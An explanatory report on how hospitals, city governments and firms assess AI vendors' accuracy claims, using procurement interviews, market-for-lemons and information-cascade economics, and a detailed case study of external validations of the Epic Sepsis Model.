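# How Hospitals, Schools, Agencies and Firms Judge AI Vendors' Claims, and Where They Go Wrong

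## What a buyer can and cannot see before signing

Hospitals, school districts, public agencies and firms increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) that someone else built. They use it to predict which patients will get worse, write up medical visits, screen visitors for weapons and answer questions from the public. An institutional buyer is an organisation that buys such a system for others to use or be subject to. Before it signs, it has to judge the vendor's claims about accuracy and safety, which it can seldom test itself.

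Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Of those hospitals, 88% had tools from a third-party developer, and 75% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. About half also reported building their own tools, though the researchers suspect that most of these are adapted commercial models. City governments build even less, and five of the seven cities that Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* had no capacity to develop AI.

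Some vendors engage in AI-washing, which means claiming that a product uses AI, or that its AI can do something, when the claim is false or unsupported. But buyers can also misjudge an honest vendor's claims, because a figure that is accurate at one hospital may not hold at another, and few buyers know how to interpret such figures.

### From need to renewal

A purchase usually starts with a need, then moves through a search, a tender or direct sale, a pilot, a contract and a renewal. Johnson and colleagues traced this process through interviews with 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024. Their sample leaned towards large cities and included no vendors, so it gives only the buyers' side. Private firms are not bound by public tender law and can buy faster, with less scrutiny.

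The need for an AI product starts in a city department, such as the police or a clinic, whose staff know their own work well but very little about the technology. Much of what they do know comes from sales representatives, whose demonstrations of what AI is for are also sales pitches. Sometimes vendors add AI features that nobody asked for to software the city already has under contract, and employees in several cities struggled to switch them off.

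IT or procurement staff then look for candidates. Some cities pay consultants, and others ask their peers, for example through the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that shares contract language and questions for vendors. Smaller cities were less likely to know that such help existed. Hospitals often consider only a supplier they already have. Those using Epic, the leading health record system, were 21 percentage points more likely than others to use predictive AI, after Richwine and colleagues adjusted for size, finances and location.

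In a formal tender, a city publishes its requirements and vendors answer in writing. One city had ten employees score each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The panel then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. IT reviewers checked security, ease of use and fit with existing systems. They did not usually ask whether the product worked, because buyers of ordinary software assume that it does what its makers programmed it to do, which is a poor assumption for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

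These cities made most of their AI purchases without a tender. Below a spending limit, an employee can pay with a city card. A city can also accept a donated system, or "piggyback" by adopting a contract that another government has already signed. The spending limits are meant to separate risky purchases from safe ones by price, which works badly for AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. The city's IT leader said his office could see little of what departments bought below the limit.

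A pilot should show the buyer how the system handles the buyer's own cases. But the cities had to negotiate and sign a contract before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so anything they learned from using it came after they had committed. Lawyers and procurement specialists settle the contract, usually starting from a standard template. They know about price, data ownership and who pays if someone sues over bias, but they are not experts in error rates. One city that could not reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. After harms appeared in use, three interviewees regretted the terms they had agreed to.

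Buyers should know much more by the time they renew, but often they don't, because vendors frequently supplied no evaluation after the system went live. One city with a gunshot detection system got neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so its staff had to invent their own metrics. Seven of the 19 interviewees thought this monitoring was the vendor's job, but a vendor has little reason to report results that would lose it the renewal.

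### Why the seller knows more

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of markets like this, using used cars as its example. Suppose quality varies evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values the same car at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so all cars sell at one price, *p*. Only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, which makes the average quality on offer *p*/2. The average car is then worth 3/2 × *p*/2 to a buyer, or three quarters of *p*, so nobody will pay *p* for it. Cutting the price drives out the best of the remaining cars, so the average car is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer, and no cars sell at any price.

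AI vendors hold the training data, the test results and the record of failures. Several of the cities asked for accuracy broken down by demographic group, and vendors turned them down. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused to answer even basic questions. If buyers cannot tell a carefully tested product from a careless one, the careful vendor cannot charge more for the testing. In Akerlof's account, dishonesty does more damage by driving honest sellers out of the market than by cheating buyers. The AI market has not collapsed, so the extreme version of his model does not describe it, but the pressure on quality is the same.

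Akerlof also listed remedies. Guarantees shift the risk to the seller, brand names let buyers retaliate when quality disappoints them, and licences certify a minimum of skill. AI buyers have weak versions of all of these. Cities have to bargain for indemnities, a vendor may have earned its reputation with a quite different product, and the employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed still wanted an outside body to vet AI systems for them.

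The owner of a used car at least learns its quality within a few months, but buyers of some other goods never do. Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton (2014), in *Credence Services*, give the example of a diner who can see the price before ordering and judge the taste after eating, but even then cannot verify that the ingredients were organic. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence qualities" for those that are expensive to judge even after purchase.

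Their main example was repair. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the argument that the customer lacks the expertise to know what the car needs, and that it is cheaper for one firm to diagnose and fix the fault. The customer can tell afterwards whether the repair was enough, but not whether all of it was necessary. Expertise makes a measurable difference. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of doctors and their families.

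Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that markets of this kind can work honestly under certain conditions, one of which is that the customer can verify what the seller supplied or the seller is liable when the remedy falls short. Buyers of AI that detects things have trouble with both. They cannot inspect the model, and they can hold the seller liable for a shortfall only if somebody notices it. Unlike the owner of a badly repaired car that fails to start, a hospital may not notice when its alarm misses a sick patient.

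### What the scores mean

How much a buyer overlooks depends on a few measures that vendors quote and buyers often misread. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for an illness that 30 of them have. The *base rate*, the share of screened patients who have the illness, is 3%. The vendor advertises 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 27 of 30. *Specificity* is the share of people without the illness whom the system correctly does not flag, here 873 of 970. The other 97 healthy patients set off false alerts.

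The hospital therefore gets 124 alerts, of which 27 (22%) are right. This percentage is the *positive predictive value*. The vendor can still truthfully call the system "90% accurate", because it sorted 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly. A useless system that never raised an alert would be 97% accurate, because it would have sorted 970 correctly.

A system's positive predictive value depends on the base rate. In a ward where 300 of 1,000 patients were ill, this system would raise 270 true alerts and 70 false ones, so 79% of its alerts would be right. A vendor that tests on a group with many sick patients will report a higher figure than an ordinary ward would see, even if the vendor reports its results accurately.

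Vendors of prediction systems often quote another number, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). These systems give each patient a risk score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The invented hospital has 30 × 970, or 29,100, pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the ill patient scores higher in about 24,700 of them. The AUROC measures only ranking and does not include the threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how many alerts staff will get or how many ill patients the system will miss.

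### Errors that leave no trace

The four possible outcomes look very different to the people who work with the system.

| Outcome | Patients | What staff see in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, alert | 27 | An alert, then treatment; if early treatment works, perhaps no illness |
| Healthy, alert | 97 | An alert that comes to nothing |
| Ill, no alert | 3 | Nothing from the system; the illness emerges later, or a nurse spots it |
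| Healthy, no alert | 873 | Nothing |

A missed case produces no alert for anyone to review, and in the chart it looks like any other late diagnosis. To find the three missed patients, the hospital would have to follow up all 876 who triggered no alert. Similarly, when a weapons scanner at a school door misses a knife, the miss goes unrecorded unless someone finds the knife later.

A prevented harm is just as hard to see. If a nurse acts on an alert and the patient never falls seriously ill, the chart may look like that of a patient who was never in danger. A vendor can count that alert as a success while a tired nurse dismisses it as a false alarm, and no one can tell from the chart alone who is right.

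Staff see false alerts every day, and the obvious response to their complaints is to raise the threshold. Suppose the invented hospital does so, and sensitivity falls to 60% while specificity rises to 98%. The system now raises 18 true alerts and about 19 false ones. Nearly half of its alerts are right, up from 22%, so it seems much improved to everyone on the ward, even though it now misses 12 patients instead of three.

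A hospital can check, at some cost, whether a model works on its own patients. A *local validation* tests the model on the hospital's own data and cases. In a *silent trial*, the system runs in real conditions but staff don't see its output, so their responses to alerts can't change the outcome. The hospital then compares the output with what happened to the patients. An *external validation* tests the model on data from places that had no part in building it. One published by outsiders can help somewhat, but the buyer's patients may differ from the patients in that data. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare, attributes most of the field's prediction failures to such differences between populations, and uses Epic's sepsis model as its example.

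Many hospitals say they check their models. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 70.7% of hospitals with predictive models in 2024 had evaluated accuracy for all or most of them, and 56.9% had evaluated bias. The trade outlet Healthcare Dive reported higher figures for the same year, 82% and 74%, from a brief by ASTP, the US health department's technology policy office. Both analyses use the American Hospital Association's survey, and the gap is probably because Huang and colleagues counted only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. Both sets of figures are self-reported, and they don't distinguish a silent trial from a glance at the vendor's own results. In the same survey, 16.8% of hospitals were unsure who had developed their models, up from 1.0% a year earlier.

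### What buyers use in place of a test

Buyers who do not test a system rely on four substitutes. A demonstration shows that the system can do the task on examples the vendor chose, but not how often it fails on the buyer's own. A quoted score, such as an AUROC or a result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule), describes performance on the data used to calculate it, and the system may perform differently elsewhere. Adoption by similar organisations is evidence that they found the product worth buying and could install it, but not that any of them checked whether it works. Self-attestation, the vendor's signed statement that it meets a requirement, records who made the claim but adds no proof that it is true.

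The city interviews include examples of all four. One team bought a chatbot without considering hallucinations, content that an AI system makes up and presents as fact; inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Jennifer, a privacy manager (the names are pseudonyms), said she asked vendors for a performance statistic but had no idea whether the answer was good. Vendors computed these figures on their own private datasets, so she could not have compared one vendor's figure with another's. A city that piggybacks on another city's contract often accepts the terms without renegotiating them, including any gaps left by questions the first city failed to ask.

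Vendors often attest to their own systems on the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet, a form where they state their training data, test conditions and performance. Some vendors refused to fill it in. Rebecca, who runs data and analytics for her city, stopped one purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary". She could do this because city policy required her review before anyone could buy. In other cities the reviewers had no such power, and many purchases went ahead without the answers.

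## Hospitals and the Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which a patient's organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it, and those who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Doctors often recognise it late. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis only after the fact. Hospitals also want a warning because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

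In 2018 Epic released a model meant to give that warning. The Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies facts from the patient's chart by fixed weights and combines them into a risk score from 0 to 100. It produces a new score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company developed the formula on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations that it did not name.

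Researchers had published more than 1,800 studies of AI programs for predicting sepsis, but hospitals had not widely adopted any of the programs. According to *Bending the patient safety curve*, a paper on AI and patient safety, Epic's model spread because the company shipped it inside record software that hospitals already had. A hospital could switch it on without searching for a supplier or running a tender, the stages at which a buyer might ask for evidence. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals, were using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

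Those customers relied on Epic's claims about the model's accuracy. The company's internal documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and researchers at some health systems had presented results jointly with Epic. Nobody independent of the company had published a test of the model.

### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran that test on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by combining the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

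Michigan's threshold was 6. At that setting the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Sepsis was present in 12% of the flagged cases, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model caught fewer than twice as many cases as the roughly 460 that a random selection of the same size would have included.

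Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, so the hospital got about 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients. Jercich and Fierce Healthcare both wrongly reported that the model found 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed. The 183 patients are 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases, including the many whom doctors treated promptly, so the model must have found more than 7% of the missed patients.

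Epic disputed the findings. Its spokesperson said that Michigan's threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more cases, whereas doctors and nurses on the wards would want a higher one. The company also said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen it. Although a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, the model would have missed even more than the two thirds of cases it already missed. The threshold also does not affect the AUROC, so it cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76.

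Epic had a better argument about the 183 patients. It said the model was meant to find people whom doctors would otherwise overlook, and here it would probably have found 183 of them. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, finding each of these patients takes a little over six hours of nursing time. Some hospitals would gladly spend that time, provided their nurses still took the alerts seriously after dozens of false ones.

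The company also denied that the model was secret. Customers could see the full formula, its inputs and Epic's accuracy figures on a website closed to outsiders. Hospitals that used the model could have checked it against their own charts, as Michigan eventually did.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic and the researchers had measured different things; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It had also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise, and when.

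The Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotic orders as an input, which could make it seem better at early warning than it was. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The antibiotic order raises the patient's score, and some hours later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares the score with the diagnosis will count this as a successful early warning, although the doctor suspected an infection first. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the diagnosis has leaked into the inputs.

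Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of later scores by evaluating the model in three ways on the same 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time discarding more of those scores.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
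| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The study took an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (which helps doctors judge how severe an infection is) as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did no better than chance on scores from before doctors had acted. A vendor who counted every score could have advertised an AUC of 0.87, which is above the top of Epic's range.

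Leakage does not explain the whole drop, because charts also hold less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, none of which depended on doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference is a rough measure of how much of the Epic model's performance came from doctors' orders. The study covers one medical centre. Doctors also sometimes order a lactate test for reasons other than suspected sepsis, so some of the discarded scores may have been useful warnings.

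The model's performance also varies between hospitals. Researchers from Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University tested it at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022, as Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes the AUROC for each hospital, which the researchers later supplied. The values ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range.

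The model's AUROC was lowest (0.54 and 0.56) in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, occurring in about 12% of encounters. It was 0.72 in the two where sepsis was rarest. AUROC does not depend directly on how common sepsis is, so the likely reason is that hospitals with a lot of sepsis tend to have very sick patients in general, and a septic patient stands out less among them.

### Twenty-two studies

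Patel and colleagues at Northwell Health, a New York health system, collected every published outside test of Epic's prediction models up to August 2025. They found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. For the five models with more than one study, they pooled the results into an average.

| Epic model | Studies | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC from outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
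| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The outside results for the sepsis, end-of-life care and readmission models fell below Epic's range by more than chance would explain. The appointments model had a bigger shortfall than the readmission model, but Patel and colleagues could not apply the same check because Epic published no margin of error for it. The deterioration model performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, so a buyer who took 0.1 off all of the company's figures would have underestimated it.

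The pooled AUROC of 0.65 for sepsis rests on less evidence than the total of 922,754 hospitalisations suggests. The nine-hospital study supplied 87% of them, and the other two studies share some patients because both come from Michigan and overlap in time. The pool also leaves out a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which found an AUROC of 0.83. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe that study in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* and note that it used billing codes to identify sepsis. Epic had also used billing codes, and the 0.83 falls within Epic's range, which fits Singh's explanation.

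Cull and colleagues also reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after staff began receiving the alerts. Dutta and colleagues could find no other evidence of better outcomes for either version of the model, and they consider this evidence weak. A hospital that pays more attention to sepsis will record more mild cases, which will lower its death rate even if treatment hasn't improved.

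A hospital could not have used the average AUROC of 0.65 to predict how well the model would work on its own patients. Patel and colleagues calculated that nearly all of the variation in the sepsis results came from real differences between sites and studies rather than from chance. They also compared the two Michigan studies, which used the same threshold of 6 and found nearly the same AUROC, but 12% of alerts were correct in one and 8% in the other. They advise hospitals to run any such model on their own patients before showing alerts to staff.

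### Version 2

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by a clinical standard called Sepsis-3, rather than by billing codes. A patient meets Sepsis-3 when doctors suspect an infection enough to order cultures and antibiotics, and a standard score of organ failure rises by at least two points at around the same time. Hospitals can also retrain the new version on their own records, which Epic calls localisation.

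In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model in live use at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it locally. Andrew Wong had also led the 2021 Michigan study. The new study covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency department visits that didn't lead to admission. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

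| Health system | Encounters | AUROC | Threshold | Alerts right, whole stay | Alerts right, next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 2% |

Epic's own AUROC range for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, which Wong and colleagues got from two Epic employees in a Microsoft Teams meeting in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues give a range of 0.84 to 0.88 for the same model, citing a document on Epic's customer site. The AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth were above both ranges. The new version also did better than version 1 at all four sites, where version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct.

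The two highest scores partly reflect the mix of patients. At Emory and MetroHealth the median encounter lasted about five hours, which suggests that most were emergency visits by people who soon went home. Someone with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below someone with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues showed how much this matters by breaking down their results from the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Patients who arrive with sepsis are also easier to spot than those who develop it in hospital, and more of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department.

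The leakage problem is much smaller in version 2. When Wong and colleagues discarded every score recorded after a doctor first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut off the scores at the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate test instead. They play this down in their discussion.

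### One patient or a hundred scores

The last two columns of the table describe the same model at the same thresholds. The share of correct alerts falls from 13–26% to 2–4% because the researchers changed what they were counting.

For the higher figures, they counted each encounter once, and an alert was correct if the patient's score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even days earlier. For the lower figures, they judged every score separately by whether sepsis began within the next four hours. Suppose a patient is scored every 15 minutes and stays above the threshold for the 24 hours before sepsis begins, which makes 96 scores. The first method counts one correct alert, while the second counts the last 16 scores as correct and the 80 before them as wrong. A patient who stays above the threshold for a day and never develops sepsis adds 96 more wrong scores under the second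 method.

At Michigan, there was one case of sepsis within four hours for every 69 scores above the threshold, compared with one for every 24 at Emory. Within 12 hours, 3% to 5% of high scores were followed by sepsis. Over the rest of the hospital stay, the figures were again roughly the same as when counted by encounter.

No hospital would send a nurse 96 alerts about one patient, and most systems can silence repeats. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the total dropped sharply, but the share of correct alerts was still low. The figure a buyer needs depends on what staff will do with an alert. If an alert puts the patient on a watch list, it is reasonable to judge it over the whole stay. If it calls a nurse to the bedside to start treatment, it is correct only if it comes a few hours before sepsis, and by that measure the model's alerts are usually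 wrong.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues think that the usual method, evaluating by patient, makes such models look better than they are. They tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston that had not retrained it. Evaluated by patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and 14.5% of its alerts were right, or about six false alerts for each true one. Evaluated by prediction, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and 4% of its alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

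Part of the gap arises because evaluators treat the two groups of patients differently. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, as evaluators commonly do, which leaves out any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Most of those stays were short, with a median under five hours compared with nearly seven days for septic patients, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

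At Tufts, silencing repeat alerts lowered the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm about a patient can silence a later alert that would have come in time. Wong and colleagues used locally trained models and a different method of counting, and found prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Because the two studies differed in both respects, their results don't show how much of the gap is due to retraining.

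### What counts as sepsis

A vendor and a buyer can also disagree about which patients have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the locally trained version 2 silently at Mass General Brigham for five and a half months and tested it against three common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The definition Medicare uses to grade hospitals gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94. The CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

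A vendor with these results could truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.94, but that figure would be a poor guide to how often the alerts are right. With a threshold set to balance missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of alerts were correct under Sepsis-3 and 6.8% under the Medicare definition, which gives the higher AUROC but counts far fewer cases. Under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases by flagging one encounter in five. No threshold made more than half of its alerts correct.

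All of these definitions leave out some of the patients a hospital would most like to find. Sepsis-3 requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whom no doctor suspected is not counted as a case, and if the model missed that patient too, the miss is not counted either. The definition can also inflate the results of a live test, because an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help the patient meet the definition and so make the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues saw no rise in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, but all four sites had already been acting on version 1. The silent tests at Tufts and Mass General Brigham avoid this problem, and they produced patient-level AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89, so any inflation in the live results is probably modest.

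In a larger omission, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because the model is unreliable without one. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, with the highest share at Michigan. These patients met the sepsis criteria before the model could give a usable score, so the published sensitivity of 60% does not cover them.

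When Patel and colleagues published their review in March 2026, Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said that most of the 22 studies concerned first-generation models and that the current sepsis model includes local training. The company pointed to the four-site test and said that its guidance already recommends local validation. The results for version 2 support Epic's main point, since they show a clearly better model.

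In August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 was released, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Retraining may be one obstacle, because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in Mass General Brigham's network together had about 11,200 encounters in the study period. At their pace, a hospital of that size working alone would need nearly three years to collect enough.

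### What 170 customers prove

Before 2021, a hospital considering the Epic Sepsis Model could have taken reassurance from the 170 organisations already using it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains why such a number can be very weak evidence that a product is good. In the paper's model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private clue that is right more often than not, and can see what earlier people chose but not their clues.

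Suppose the people are hospitals, and each hospital's clue is right 70% of the time. Hospital 1 follows its clue, so hospital 2 can infer what that clue was. If hospital 2's own clue agrees, it makes the same choice. If the two clues conflict, they cancel out and it tosses a coin. If both adopt, hospital 3 knows that hospital 1's clue was favourable and that hospital 2's probably was. Even if hospital 3's own clue is unfavourable, the odds are still about 1.3 to 1 in favour of adopting, so it adopts.

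Hospital 4 realises that hospital 3 would have adopted whatever its clue was, so it learns nothing from hospital 3's choice. That leaves it in the same position hospital 3 was in, so it adopts too, as does every hospital after it. This is an *informational cascade*. The adoptions reflect the clues of only two hospitals, even though they look like a growing consensus.

A cascade can easily settle on the wrong answer. If the product is bad, hospital 1 adopts it with a probability of 0.3. Hospital 2 then adopts it if it also has a misleading clue (0.3), or if it has a correct clue but the coin toss favors adopting (0.7 × 0.5), for a total of 0.65. The chance that both adopt is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. If the two choose differently, their clues cancel out and hospital 3 starts afresh. Repeating this calculation for later hospitals shows that, about a quarter of the time, nearly all of them adopt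 the bad product. If 100 hospitals had shared their clues and followed the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

The theory assumes that every hospital has looked at some evidence, which gives hospitals too much credit. A hospital that switched on a bundled feature without testing it would have done so whether or not the feature worked, so its choice is no evidence of whether the feature works, even if a hundred other hospitals did the same. Most hospitals that did look at evidence had the same evidence, Epic's own documents, so their decisions were not independent.

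Adoption largely follows the record software a hospital uses. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 90% of hospitals with the leading record vendor used predictive AI in 2024, against 50% of the rest. Richwine and colleagues found that the leading vendor's customers used about two more kinds of AI, out of a possible 16, even after adjusting for size, ownership and finances. A neighbouring hospital's use of Epic's sepsis model is therefore mostly evidence that it uses Epic's record software, and only weak evidence that the model works well.

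Using the model on the wards did not correct hospitals' impression of its accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across thousands of patients. A hospital that asked nurses at a neighbouring hospital about the model would have heard a lot about false alerts but little about the 1,709 cases it missed.

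Cascades should also be fragile. They rest on a few clues, so a modest amount of public evidence should overturn them, and the Michigan study provided much more than that. Hospitals did respond to some extent. The number of organisations on version 1 fell from 170 in 2021 to 125 in May 2025, and some of those that left will have moved to version 2. But the theory explains how version 1 spread better than why more than 100 organisations were still running it four years later. The most likely reason they kept it is inertia, since a hospital that has built its sepsis routines around an alert has to do work to replace it and none to keep it.

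Copying another hospital's settings is riskier than copying its choice of product. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Emory needed an alert threshold of 37 and Michigan needed 14. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have had far fewer alerts and missed many more patients.

### How many hospitals test

Hospitals' adoption of a model would be real evidence that it works if most of them tested it on their own patients, and surveys seem to show that a growing share do. McDill (2025) reported in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that, in the 2023 data, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. In the 2024 data, the figures were 82% and 74%.

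Most of that rise comes from comparing two different measures. Both sets of figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey, which asked what share of a hospital's models it had evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". The options were all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The 82% and 74% count every hospital that had evaluated even a few of its models, while the 61% and 44% closely match the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of them. Chang and colleagues print the question and give both measures for both years in their ASTP brief on the survey.

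| Hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| All or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

On a like-for-like comparison, the share of hospitals that tested at least some of their models barely changed. The share that tested most of them rose by 8 percentage points for accuracy and 13 for bias, and Huang and colleagues found almost the same rise. The small gap between 61% and 63% probably comes from different ways of handling missing answers.

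The wording also sets a higher bar than the headlines suggest, since hospitals should not have counted reading the vendor's results as an evaluation. But the survey did not ask how many patients the hospital had used, what it had found or whether it had changed anything as a result. One person, usually the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. Of those using predictive AI, almost none said they had checked nothing, but 15% did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy and 21% did not know about bias.

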